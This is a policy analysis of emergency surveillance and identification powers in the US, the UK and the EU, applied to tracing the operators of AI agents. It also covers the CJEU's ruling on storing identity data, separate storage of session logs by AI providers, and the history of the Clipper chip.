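The third US power comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs the surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. A special court considers the government's applications in secret. Section 1805(e) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Issuance of order*) lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance in an emergency but requires that one of the court's judges be informed at the time. The judge therefore knows from the first day that an application is due. The FBI's exigent letters had no equivalent requirement, and many of the promised subpoenas never came.

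The Attorney General must also have enough facts to support an ordinary order, including probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This makes the power a poor fit for the early hours of an AI agent incident, when investigators may not yet know who is behind the attack and would find it hard to show such a link.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978) set the original deadline at 24 hours. Congress extended it to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. According to congressional testimony in early 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations since the attacks of September 2001, over three times as many as his predecessors had signed in the previous 23 years. The longer deadline may have made the procedure more attractive, but it can't explain the whole increase, because the government was also investigating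 far more suspected terrorists.

There is a reasonable case for seven days. The court normally wants to see a proposed application a week before it rules, and lawyers who must finish one overnight are more likely to make mistakes. But seven days also lets investigators start surveillance, find what they were looking for and stop before a judge has read any of the justification.

If the judge refuses approval, the government can't use the information, or evidence derived from it, in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal officials also can't use or disclose what they learned about a "United States person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident, without that person's consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm and the Attorney General approves. The Attorney General is also responsible for checking that officials obey these limits, which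 is awkward because the Attorney General authorised the surveillance. The U.S. Code requires the judge to have notice served on any United States person named in the application, although the court can postpone or drop this requirement.

### The UK's urgent warrants

In the UK, a minister's decision to issue an interception warrant normally needs advance approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the minister issue the warrant first if it is urgent. Under *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*, the commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. A warrant issued on a Friday evening can therefore run without review until the following Wednesday, or longer if there is a public holiday.

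The UK deadline applies to the judge's decision, and was temporarily extended to nine working days during the Covid-19 pandemic. US wiretap law sets a deadline only for the application, so a wiretap can continue while the judge considers the application. The EU's 48-hour limit for certain emergency orders is also a deadline for seeking validation, not for the decision.

If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, it lapses and the surveillance must stop as soon as reasonably practicable. The commissioner can also order the material destroyed or set conditions on its use. *Part 5 Equipment interference* applies the same three-day limit to urgent warrants for "equipment interference", which means hacking into phones and computers. Stopping a hack can be harder than switching off a wiretap, so *Failure to approve warrant issued in urgent case* lets the commissioner authorise further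 hacking to end the first intrusion.

The UK rules are more lenient towards officials than US wiretap law. Anything officials did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful, and the commissioner decides whether the material must be destroyed. The commissioner may first hear from the "affected parties", whom the Act defines as the person who issued the warrant and the person it was addressed to. The target has no say at this stage and may not know that the surveillance happened.

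### How often judges refuse

The UK publishes the best figures because it counts urgent warrants separately. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that houses the judicial commissioners, records 829 urgent warrants for targeted interception and equipment interference in 2024, the latest year available. It does not give the number of refusals that concerned urgent cases.

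| Applications | Considered | Refused | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK targeted interception, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | 264 |
| UK targeted equipment interference, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 | 565 |
| US wiretaps, 2014 | 3,555 | 1 | Not counted separately |
| US wiretaps, 2015 | 4,148 | 0 | Not counted separately |
| US intelligence surveillance, 2025 (final applications) | 250 | 0 | Not counted separately |
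| US intelligence surveillance and searches, 2025 (proposed applications) | 257 | 3, and 15 in part | Not counted separately |

UK commissioners refused between zero and about 1% of urgent warrants, depending on how many of the nine refusals in the table concerned urgent ones.

Summaries of the federal courts' annual reports in infoDOCKET's *2014 Wiretap Report Released by US Courts* (2015) and The Washington Times (2016) together show one refusal in about 7,700 US wiretap applications. Judges authorised far fewer wiretaps in 2025 (1,735), and the summary of that year's report doesn't mention refusals or emergencies. The list of figures that Congress requires in the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* also omits emergency authorisations. The public therefore can't tell from these reports how often US officials use either power, or how often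 judges overrule them.

The two rows for the intelligence court cover much the same work. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications, and in 2025 the court approved every one that asked for electronic surveillance. The court system counts the proposals the government submits beforehand. The court granted 157 of these 257 proposals unchanged, modified 82, and refused the rest in whole or in part. The approval rate was therefore 100% or 61%, depending on whether the count includes changes the government made after hearing the judges' concerns.

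The choice of count can also distort comparisons over time. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected only 21 applications in roughly 40 years, then refused 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017 alone. Some of that jump may be real, but the 2017 figures come from the court system, which includes refusals that the Justice Department's count omits.

### Careful applicants or deferential judges

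IPCO takes the low refusal rate as a good sign. Its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the rate to careful preparation by public authorities and a rigorous approach by the commissioners. Officials who know that a judge will read their reasons will probably drop weak cases before applying, so even a strict judge might have little to refuse.

The less flattering explanation is that judges rarely second-guess the government. They hear only one side, often about threats they cannot independently assess. Critics have called the US intelligence court a "rubber stamp" for this reason. Granick and colleagues, most of whom work for civil liberties groups, argue that US wiretapping has grown enormously since 1968 even though a judge must approve it, and that courts have not strictly enforced the rule that investigators must try other methods first. In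 the UK, commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, under which a judge checks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable instead of making it afresh.

Requests for more information or changes are better evidence here than refusals, because both explanations predict a refusal rate close to zero. In 2024, commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases and approved most of them after receiving an adequate answer or a revised application. The pattern is clearer for communications data, such as who holds an account and when they used it, which is the kind of record that attribution needs. IPCO's own staff decide most of these applications, normally in advance. Of about 320,500 decisions in 2024, they rejected 65 and sent back 29,129, or 9%, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary.

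This evidence supports IPCO's explanation for ordinary applications, but it applies poorly to emergencies. Before a measure starts, a reviewer can send a weak application back, and the official can narrow the request or abandon it. After an emergency measure starts, the official can improve the paperwork but not the original decision. Officials who act in a hurry should also make more mistakes. If judges applied the same standard, they would probably refuse emergency measures more often than ordinary ones, yet the UK figures imply a refusal rate of at most 1%. Either officials are unusually careful in emergencies or judges are more lenient about emergency measures.

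There is good reason to suspect that judges show some leniency in these reviews. By the time a judge looks at an emergency wiretap, it may have led the police to a kidnapped child. Refusing approval would then seem perverse, and under US wiretap law it could jeopardize the evidence against the kidnapper. To guard against this leniency, the official could file a short statement of reasons before seeing any results, and the judge could rule on that statement alone.

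Judges also depend on officials to tell them the truth. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry into how two British courts came to receive false evidence in a case involving MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. The inquiry found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. The case did not concern urgent warrants, but a commissioner with three days to review one has even less chance to discover that the facts are wrong. In 2023, the foreign secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain documents, and the government did not release them until September 2024.

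Independent review does not stop officials from overusing the "urgent" label either. IPCO reports that public authorities were marking more communications data applications as "Priority 2", a grade meant only for urgent operational needs, and that this was straining its resources. Its 2025–26 budget is about 4% smaller than the previous year's, although applications keep rising. A court reviewing emergency lookups of AI accounts could face the same problem, particularly if agents cause incidents faster than judges can review them.

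Review by even a deferential judge would have made the FBI's exigent letters harder to hide. The FBI would have had to write down its reason for each request and send it to a court within 48 hours, so the court would have known how many requests there were. For the public to benefit too, the court would need to publish the number of emergency applications, late filings and refusals, which the US reports do not include.

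### What a judge can undo once a name is known

After-the-fact review works best for measures that take time. A wiretap may run for weeks, so a judge who refuses it on the third day prevents most of the intrusion. But a provider can look up the name behind an account in seconds, so a refusal two days later comes too late to prevent the intrusion.

The judge can still limit what happens next by excluding evidence, ordering the data destroyed or making sure that the person is told. Exclusion helps if the case reaches a court, but many investigations never do. An officer who has learned a name will also still know it after the ruling, and may look for a lawful route to the same person, such as a tip or a public record that would have meant nothing without the name. US intelligence law excludes evidence "derived from" surveillance that a judge refused to approve, but a defendant may find it hard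 to prove what led investigators to the evidence.

US wiretap law requires the government to keep recordings for at least ten years under a judge's control, even when the judge has refused approval. This preserves evidence of what officials did but leaves private conversations in storage. A UK commissioner can order everything destroyed, which protects the target but could make a later complaint harder to prove. After a mistaken lookup, a court could keep a sealed record of the request and have every other copy of the name deleted.

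Section 1805 also has a stricter rule for the rare case where a foreign target enters the United States and a gap in surveillance would endanger someone's life. An intelligence agency can then continue surveillance for up to 72 hours while it seeks emergency authorisation. If neither the Attorney General nor the court approves, the agency may not keep what it gathered during that time, unless the information indicates a threat to life or of serious injury. A ban on keeping information is easier to audit than a ban on using it, because an inspector can search a database for information that should have been deleted but has no way to check what an investigator remembers.

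None of these provisions lets the judge recover a name from people outside the government. If the police told the bicycle shop's owner who was behind the traffic, and the owner posted the retailer's name online, the judge's refusal would come too late. The retailer might lose a little goodwill, but a journalist's source or a dissident who ran an agent under a pseudonym could lose much more. The FBI deleted the reporters' phone records that it had wrongly obtained, but it could not guarantee that nobody remembered whom the reporters had called.

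The timing of review should therefore depend on how easily each step can be reversed. A provider can delete preserved logs or restore a suspended account, though the operator may lose business in the meantime. The provider can safely take both steps immediately and have a judge or other independent body review them within a day or two. Nobody can take back a disclosed name, so the judge should rule before disclosure unless someone's life is in danger. Until then, the provider would find the account, suspend it and hold the name under seal. If the judge refused the request, the provider would restore the account, and nobody outside the company would have learned whose it was.

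## The EU's eight-hour production order and the limits on storing identity data

European Union law treats the name behind an account as less sensitive than the account's contents. In an emergency, the police can sometimes obtain the name before a judge or prosecutor has reviewed their reasons. This power comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state order a provider in another to hand over stored data, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. The order is binding, whereas US law lets a provider decline an emergency request.

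An order covers only data that the provider still has, so a provider that has lawfully deleted the data does not have to comply. The Regulation does not require providers to store data in case an order arrives. Whether a state can require them to keep identity data depends largely on rulings of the EU's highest court, including a 2024 judgment about illegal file-sharing.

### Who can order what

Previously, a German prosecutor who wanted records from a company in Ireland usually had to go through the Irish authorities or hope the company would cooperate. Now the prosecutor can send an order straight to the company's designated office in the EU, wherever the company stores the data. A company with no EU office must appoint a legal representative in the EU. Every member state except Denmark takes part. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026)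 explains that Ireland matters most because big technology companies hold so much data there.

Orders are available only in criminal cases, and only for a specific offence that has already taken place. The bicycle shop could not use one to find the retailer, because the flood was an accident and probably not a crime. If somebody had attacked the shop deliberately, the checks on an order would depend on the type of data requested.

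| Data | Offences covered | Who must issue or validate the order | Validation afterwards in an emergency? | Is the provider's home state notified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, such as a name, address or payment details | All | A judge or public prosecutor | Yes | No |
| IP addresses, ports and times, if needed only to identify a user | All | A judge or public prosecutor | Yes | No |
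| Other traffic data, such as a history of logins | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some others, including attacks on computer systems | A judge | No | Yes, unless the offence and the person's home are both in the ordering state |
| Content | The same | A judge | No | The same |

An authority can also order a provider to preserve any kind of data for 60 days, extendable by 30, while the authority prepares a request. This is the least intrusive step, and a prosecutor can order it for any offence.

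### What counts as an emergency

The Regulation defines an emergency as "an imminent threat to the life, physical integrity or safety of a person". The word "imminent" makes this stricter than the US exception, from which Congress removed "immediate".

The definition also covers an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, if its disruption or destruction would imminently endanger someone's life, physical integrity or safety. That danger can come from serious harm to "the provision of basic supplies to the population" or to the core functions of the state. If an agent were about to shut down a city's water supply, the police would not have to identify a particular person at risk. A US provider could reach the same conclusion, but it would have to decide for itself that losing the water supply would put people in physical danger.

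Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor one on the bicycle shop would qualify for the eight-hour limit, so the ten-day limit would apply. The eight hours also start only when the provider receives the order, so the police must already know which provider to send it to. For a week, Hugging Face did not know which provider that was.

### Order first, validation within 48 hours

Normally, a police force or other investigating authority must have a judge or prosecutor validate its order before sending it. Article 4(5) lets the authority send the order first if all of these conditions hold:

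- There is an emergency, and the authority cannot get validation in time.
- It wants only subscriber data or data needed to identify a user, or it wants the provider to preserve data.
- National law would let it do the same in a similar domestic case.

Because of the last condition, police in some countries will have this power while police in others do not.

The authority must then seek validation without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the authority must withdraw the order immediately and delete the data or restrict its use. If the police send an order at midnight on Friday, the provider has to supply the name by 8 a.m. on Saturday, but the police can wait until midnight on Sunday to ask for validation. The Regulation sets no deadline for the answer.

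The reviewer may also be less independent than the judges who review US wiretaps and UK urgent warrants. A public prosecutor can validate these orders, and in many countries prosecutors direct criminal investigations. Under the Regulation's preamble, they should weigh the evidence on both sides, but this is a weaker safeguard than review by someone with no stake in the case.

Nobody in the provider's home state reviews an order for a name, but content gets stronger protection. A judge must approve an order for content in advance, even in an emergency, and the home state usually gets a copy. It then has 96 hours to object, for example because the order would violate press freedom or because the conduct is not a crime there. By the time it objects, the provider will probably have handed over the data, so the ordering authority would have to delete it or restrict its use.

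Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, objects to this gap. In *Nu kan utländska myndigheter begära ut din persondata* (Alexandersson, 2026), he complains that Swedish providers must sometimes hand over data about conduct that is legal in Sweden, often without the Swedish authorities knowing. He thinks it naive to assume that every EU government respects the rule of law. He worries most about people who criticize a government under a pseudonym, because that government lacks only their names.

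A provider is poorly placed to fill the gap. The certificate it receives omits the case summary and the reasons the order is necessary, both of which a notified home state would see. The provider can warn that an order may interfere with press freedom, but only based on what the certificate contains. If the police want the name behind an account used by a journalist's source, the provider may have no way to know that the user is a source.

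The authority must inform the person concerned without undue delay and explain how to challenge the order, although it can delay or omit this notice on grounds such as protecting the investigation. US law on emergency disclosure contains no such duty.

Member states must be able to fine providers up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover for not complying, and the Regulation protects providers from liability to users for obeying an order in good faith. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) adds that a provider and its EU representative can both be liable for the same failure. But a fine would come too late to help in an emergency, because the ordering authority must first ask the provider's home state to enforce the order, and that state has up to five working days to decide whether to recognise it.

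### The first months

Authorities had begun sending orders by late September, when some member states were still passing the necessary laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Portugal published its law two days after the Regulation took effect and gave providers six months to appoint a contact, as The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026) reports.

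France was further behind. Its magistrates could not use the new orders at all, and several pressed the government to act, according to *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (Loupia, 2026). *E-evidence* (Lassalle, 2026) reports that France had still not put the system into operation by mid-October, although it should have passed its law on providers' contact points by February. The magistrates' frustration is understandable, because more than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence in another country, according to a Europol and Eurojust report described in *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

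The technical channel could solve much of the forgery problem. Under the Regulation, authorities send orders over a network that links national systems, with a qualified electronic signature, a type that EU law regulates. A provider that received an order this way would not have to judge an unfamiliar police force by its email address. If the network is unavailable, authorities can use other secure means that let the provider check authenticity.

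The European Commission acknowledged that member states were at different stages of technical readiness, so Judge-Raza warned providers to expect temporary channels and delays in joining the network. In *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, a November talk for network operators, Handsche (2026) cautioned that the rollout might not be finished when orders started to arrive. He also listed practical problems, including a file-size limit and logs that providers had already deleted. Someone forging an order can also exploit both the eight-hour deadline and the threat of a fine.

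There are no official EU-wide figures yet. Member states must send the Commission their first statistics by the end of March 2027, and the Commission's first annual report is not due until June 2028. The statistics will be better than those on US emergency orders because they must include the number of orders sent under the emergency exception, the average time providers took to supply data, and the number of cases in which a judge or prosecutor refused validation afterwards. A high refusal rate would suggest that police were misusing the exception, but a rate near zero would be hard to interpret, as it is in the UK.

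### When a state may require providers to store identity data

In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a French scheme against online piracy. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people sharing films and music, and a public authority called Hadopi asked internet providers for the subscribers' names. Hadopi warned people after a first and second offence and could refer them to prosecutors after a third. Four associations, including the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the French courts to annul the decree behind the scheme.

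The scheme only worked if internet companies had recorded which customer used which IP address. In earlier rulings, the Court had let states require these records for all customers only to fight serious crime or protect national security. On 30 April 2024, it allowed the requirement for crime in general, provided that the stored data does not permit precise conclusions about anyone's private life. The Court reasoned that a list of IP addresses and names reveals little by itself, but a great deal when combined with the websites a person visited or the people they contacted.

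National law must therefore keep the data sets apart:

1. Companies must store identity data, IP addresses and other kinds of data separately.
2. The separation must be "genuinely watertight", which requires a secure and reliable computer system.
3. If the company has to link an address to a name, it must use a technical process that leaves the separation intact.
4. A public authority other than the one requesting data must regularly check that the separation works.

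The law must also limit storage to the period that is strictly necessary.

Whether an authority needs prior approval from a court or independent body depends on what it would learn. It needs none if it would learn only who used an IP address at a certain time. But Hadopi also knew which files each person had shared, and titles can reveal someone's politics, health or sex life. The Court accepted that one or two offences were unlikely to reveal such details. Before Hadopi linked a person's name to their files for a third time, however, a court or independent body had to review the case, and software alone could not do the review.

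La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the judgment a "major U-turn" and argued that it authorised mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes and without prior review. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, in the European criminal-law journal eucrim, also concluded, more moderately, that the Court had partly departed from its strict approach. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) explained why the judgment mattered for a new EU data retention law that the Commission was expected to propose in 2026.

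The critics are right that the judgment permits general retention. A state can make internet companies record the IP addresses of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, even if it only wants to catch minor offenders. This is standing surveillance in the sense that collection is continuous, although nobody needs to look at most of the records. The claim about prior review is accurate for Hadopi's first two warnings but not for the third.

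The Court's best argument is that an IP address may be the only lead to someone who commits an offence online, so without these records many offences would go unpunished. Separation reduces the harm of collecting the records, but it relies on companies to build the systems properly and on inspectors to notice if they don't. A future government could also loosen the rules on access once the records exist.

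### Whether an order reaches an AI provider

The e-Evidence Regulation does not mention AI. Besides communications services, it covers online services that "store or otherwise process data" for their users, but only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Its preamble gives cloud hosting as an example and excludes services such as online legal advice.

A chatbot that saves conversations and files so that users can return to them has a good chance of meeting this test, as does a platform that stores an agent's memory between tasks. The case is weaker for the bare connection through which many agents use a model, where a harness sends text and receives text back. The provider may keep a log for 30 days, but mainly to detect abuse, not to store data for the customer. Under a zero-retention arrangement, it stores even less. The Regulation may therefore cover a company's chatbot but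 not the service that matters most for tracing agents.

The company that rents out the agent's computer is much easier to classify, because the rules clearly cover hosting. If the attack on the bicycle shop were deliberate, the police could order that company to name its customer and might never need the AI provider. This would fail if the attacker had hijacked someone else's computer or rented one under a false name. The account with the AI provider could then be a valuable second lead.

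If the Regulation covers the AI provider, the operator's name, email address and payment details are subscriber data. IP addresses, ports, times and their technical equivalents belong to a separate category, "data requested for the sole purpose of identifying the user". The distinction has little practical effect, since the police can obtain both kinds for any offence and, in an emergency, before the order is validated. The times of an operator's sessions are normally traffic data, and prompts and responses are content.

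A request for the name behind a piece of text is harder to classify. Suppose the police have a paragraph that an agent posted and ask an AI provider which customer's model wrote it. The provider would return only a name, so a prosecutor could arguably approve the order. But to find the name, the provider would have to search the content of many customers' sessions, and the answer would also tell the police what that customer's agent had written. The reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net* supports asking a judge first, at least when the text could reveal something about the operator's private life. In the United States, investigators obtained a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts.

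Orders normally go to the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data. For prompts sent from a business account, that may be the business rather than the AI provider. The police can go straight to the AI provider if they cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if contacting it might harm the investigation. These exceptions suit an agent whose operator is unknown or under suspicion.

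US law could also delay access to prompts. Judge-Raza notes that the Stored Communications Act may bar a US company from producing content even when the European order is valid. If the company objects within the deadline, the order is suspended while the authority that issued it reconsiders. If the authority upholds the order, it stays suspended while a court in the authority's country reviews the conflict. The Act does not bar companies from giving customer records to foreign governments, so a European authority is more likely to get an operator's name from a US company than the operator's prompts.

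### Separate storage for session logs

*La Quadrature du Net* concerned internet access companies, so it does not directly settle what a state could require of AI providers. But a law requiring them to keep records would probably raise similar questions, and the Court's approach suggests treating the parts of a session log differently. The judgment does not support compulsory storage of everyone's prompts, which reveal far more than an IP address. A requirement to store each session's account, time and source address would be easier to defend.

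Those few records could let the provider find the account without reading any prompts, even if the customer had a zero-retention arrangement. The retailer's harness runs on a single rented computer, which contacts both the bicycle shop and the model's provider, so the same IP address could appear in both companies' records. The provider could find the account from the address and the time, though it would also need the port number if many customers shared the address. The method would fail if the agent reached the shop through a proxy or a separate browsing service, and the provider would then need the text.

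A provider that applied the Court's rule could divide its records into four stores.

| Store | What it holds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer number, name, contact and payment details | Billing and legal staff |
| Connections | Session number, random account code, time, source address and port | Incident staff |
| Text | Session number, prompts and responses, for a short period | Search software, which shows incident staff only the matches |
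| Link | Which account code belongs to which customer number | Software that requires a case number and two approvals, and records every use |

When the shop complained, incident staff would search the connections, or the text if necessary, and find an account code. They could suspend that code and send its holder an automatic warning without learning that it belonged to the retailer. Only a valid order or a threat to someone's life would justify using the link between the code and its holder's identity. An outside inspector could check the record of when the link was used against the orders the company had received.

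The separation would be imperfect. Prompts often contain names, email addresses and company documents, so anyone who read the retailer's matching session might recognise the retailer immediately. Random codes also offer limited protection if they never change, because staff could piece together one customer's activity over months. The provider could change the codes regularly, but then it would need the link to find a customer's older sessions. Small providers may lack the staff to keep the four roles apart.

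A dishonest or careless company could also bypass the arrangement, since it would own all four stores. An independent body could hold the link instead, so that neither the provider nor the police could identify a customer without its help. That body would have to answer requests at any hour, and its database would become a target for thieves and governments.

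## The Clipper chip: why key escrow failed

Key escrow means depositing copies of encryption keys with third parties so that authorities can later read encrypted messages. In 1993, the US government proposed it for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would hold the keys, and police with a wiretap order could use them to listen in. AT&T sold a telephone device containing the necessary chip, known as Clipper, but hardly anyone outside the government bought it. The government had abandoned the policy by the end of the decade.

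### The bargain

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls when fitted between the handset and the base. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories soon afterwards, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the US government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. By his account, the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it.

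The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Buyers would get Skipjack, a strong cipher with 80-bit keys and about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, the existing federal standard. In exchange, the government would keep a way to decrypt their calls. NIST adopted the design as a voluntary federal standard ten months later, despite what USACM (1994), the US policy committee of a computing society, called "substantial negative comment".

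The administration hoped to make Clipper the default without passing a law. US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Products with escrow would get much easier terms. The Justice Department also announced it would buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials hoped that escrowed encryption would reduce demand for products that police could not decrypt.

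Without that effect on the market, the plan made little sense, because a criminal could buy a different product. *Encryption policy for the global information infrastructure* cites FBI director Louis Freeh's statement that he would have to seriously consider a compulsory scheme if public acceptance of Clipper did not increase.

### From a wiretap order to a readable call

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the system as it stood in mid-1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so their article is a good guide to the design. It does not assess how well the safeguards would work.

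| Item | What it did | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | Gave each chip a unique number | The chip and both escrow agents |
| Device key | Unlocked the session key of any call the device made | The chip, with half of the key at each escrow agent |
| Session key | Encrypted a single call | The two phones on the call |
| Family key | Hid the identifier from ordinary eavesdroppers | Every chip, and the police decryption computer |

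The escrow agents were NIST and a division of the Treasury. When technicians programmed a chip, a computer split its device key K into two components, K₁ and K₂, so that:

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K₁ is 0110 and K₂ is 1101, then K is 1011. Somebody who has only K₁ learns nothing about K, because every possible key is still equally likely. The computer also encrypted both components with another key, which it made from numbers that the two agents supplied, so neither agent could read even its own component without the other's help.

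At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a session key S. Each chip then sent an "access field" of 128 bits:

access field = E<sub>F</sub>[ E<sub>K</sub>(S), device identifier, check value ]

Here F is the family key, and E<sub>K</sub>(S) means S encrypted with K. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, the identifier 32 and the check value 16. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received an access field that passed the check. Every encrypted call therefore carried its own session key, encrypted so that only someone with both the family key and the device key could recover it.

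A wiretap then went through these steps:

1. The police obtained an order for a phone line, and the phone company sent them the line's traffic.
2. If the traffic seemed to be encrypted, they passed it through a special computer. It opened the access field with the family key and displayed the device identifier, while the session key stayed locked.
3. They sent the identifier to both escrow agents with a certificate that gave the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the serial number of the computer. A government lawyer had to confirm the authority.
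4. At each agent, two officers opened a double-locked safe and copied the component for that device onto a disk. They carried the disk to the police by hand.
5. The officers checked the computer's serial number and loaded their disks, and the computer combined the components into the device key.
6. The device key unlocked the session key of each call, and the session key decrypted both sides of the conversation. The police could also decrypt calls they had recorded while they waited.
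7. By the time the order expired, the police had to erase the device key, and both agents had to receive confirmation.

The government planned a later, automated version that would make calls readable within two hours of both escrow agents receiving a valid certificate. In 1994, the speed depended on how fast four officers could travel with their disks, and the agents had not yet released any keys for a real investigation. The two-hour goal also excluded the time needed to get the wiretap order.

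### Oversight without a remedy

On paper, Clipper had much better controls than the FBI's exigent letters. The police could use a released key only on the computer named in the certificate. Both escrow agents logged every request and release, and had to alert the Justice Department if they got no confirmation that the police had erased a key. The department would also audit the system periodically.

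But all of these bodies belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would request the keys. The escrow agents had no duty to ask whether a wiretap was justified. The Attorney General had written the release procedures and could change them without telling the public. The procedures stated that they gave no rights to the people whose calls the police intercepted. Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* quotes a Justice Department letter saying that breaching the procedures would not even give a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence.

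If an escrow agent wrongly released someone's key, that person could sue whoever carried out an illegal wiretap, but probably not the agent. A bill introduced in 1994 would have allowed claims for wilful disclosure, but Congress did not pass it. The National Research Council notes that an ordinary escrow agent, such as one that holds a deed during a house sale, has no stake in the outcome and is legally liable for its mistakes, but neither was true of Clipper's agents.

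### Binding an identifier to its sender

In 1994, Blaze found that the 16-bit check, with only 65,536 possible values, was too short to guarantee that an access field was genuine.

A year later, Frankel and Yung described a flaw that was more dangerous for innocent people. In tests with real Clipper chips, they showed that a message could carry a genuine access field from somebody else's device. The field identified a device, but nothing in the system proved that this device had encrypted the message. Cryptographers call such a proof "binding" because it ties an identifier to its sender.

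Without binding, the police could follow an identifier to a person who had nothing to do with the crime. They would send the escrow agents a valid certificate that listed the wrong device, the agents would correctly release the key, and the police could then decrypt that person's calls. Dividing the key between two honest agents would not help, because neither would have a reason to refuse. A guilty person could also exploit the flaw by using an identifier as evidence that they were somewhere else.

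A police officer might notice the wrong person speaking on a voice call but would have no such clue when reading text, and the government planned to use the same escrow system for computer data. Frankel and Yung argued that the designers could have prevented the problem, for example by making each session key depend on the identities of both devices.

Any identifier that an AI agent shows to a website has the same weakness if others can copy it. If a criminal attacked the bicycle shop using the retailer's identifier, the shop would wrongly trace the attack to the retailer, even if everyone who handled the complaint followed the rules. The agent can prevent simple copying by digitally signing each request, including its destination and the time, so that nobody can reuse the signature for a different request.

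But the signature would still be valid if the criminal had stolen the retailer's signing key or hijacked its agent. A provider should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and check its session log for the reported activity before suspending anyone. AI providers are better placed to catch a false match than Clipper's escrow agents, who had no second record to compare with the identifier.

### Why customers did not buy it

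AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 telephone security devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. That figure covers four models, two of which did not contain a Clipper chip. If the Justice Department bought the 9,000 it ordered, private customers bought at most about 6,000 across all four models. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* describes the government as the only major customer and says most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

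Price was one obstacle, since each device cost more than $1,000. But escrow explains little of that price. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, less than 3% of the price of the device, and AT&T's original device, which had no escrow, was also expensive.

Cost mattered more for the larger plan to put escrow into computers. Blaze points out that software could already encrypt data at almost no cost per copy, while Clipper required a special chip in every machine. Manufacturers would have had to charge customers extra for a feature that benefited the police.

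People bought escrow when it helped them. The NSA sought 750,000 cards that used the same escrow system, mainly for a Defense Department messaging network. Companies also bought software that let an administrator recover files after an employee left. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) explains why this demand did not extend to telephones. A business may need to recover an old file, but if the key to a phone call fails, the callers can hang up and try again.

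### Why the government gave up

Despite poor sales, the administration kept promoting revised versions of escrow until at least 1997. The revisions help show which objections were decisive.

One objection was that Skipjack, the cipher, was secret. The NSA had classified it so that nobody could build a version without escrow, but this also prevented most experts from checking it. Five outside reviewers found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, although they had limited time. Draft export rules in November 1995 required a published cipher instead. In July 1996, the White House responded to the objection to government custody by proposing that "trusted private sector parties" hold the keys.

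Secrecy and government custody increased distrust of key escrow, but removing them did not save it. The change in custody was also only partial, because the draft rules still required a private escrow agent to be certified by the US government or by a foreign government that had an agreement with the United States.

The best evidence on why the Clipper chip failed comes from *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for which Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute. Most of them said the main reason was industry's fear of losing foreign customers. A German bank had little reason to buy a product that the US government could decrypt when it could get one without that feature elsewhere. In 1993, a trade association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones.

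An international agreement could have removed this disadvantage by making everyone's products equally open to the police. But in 1997 the OECD, a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, declined to support escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" in the decision to stop pursuing escrow.

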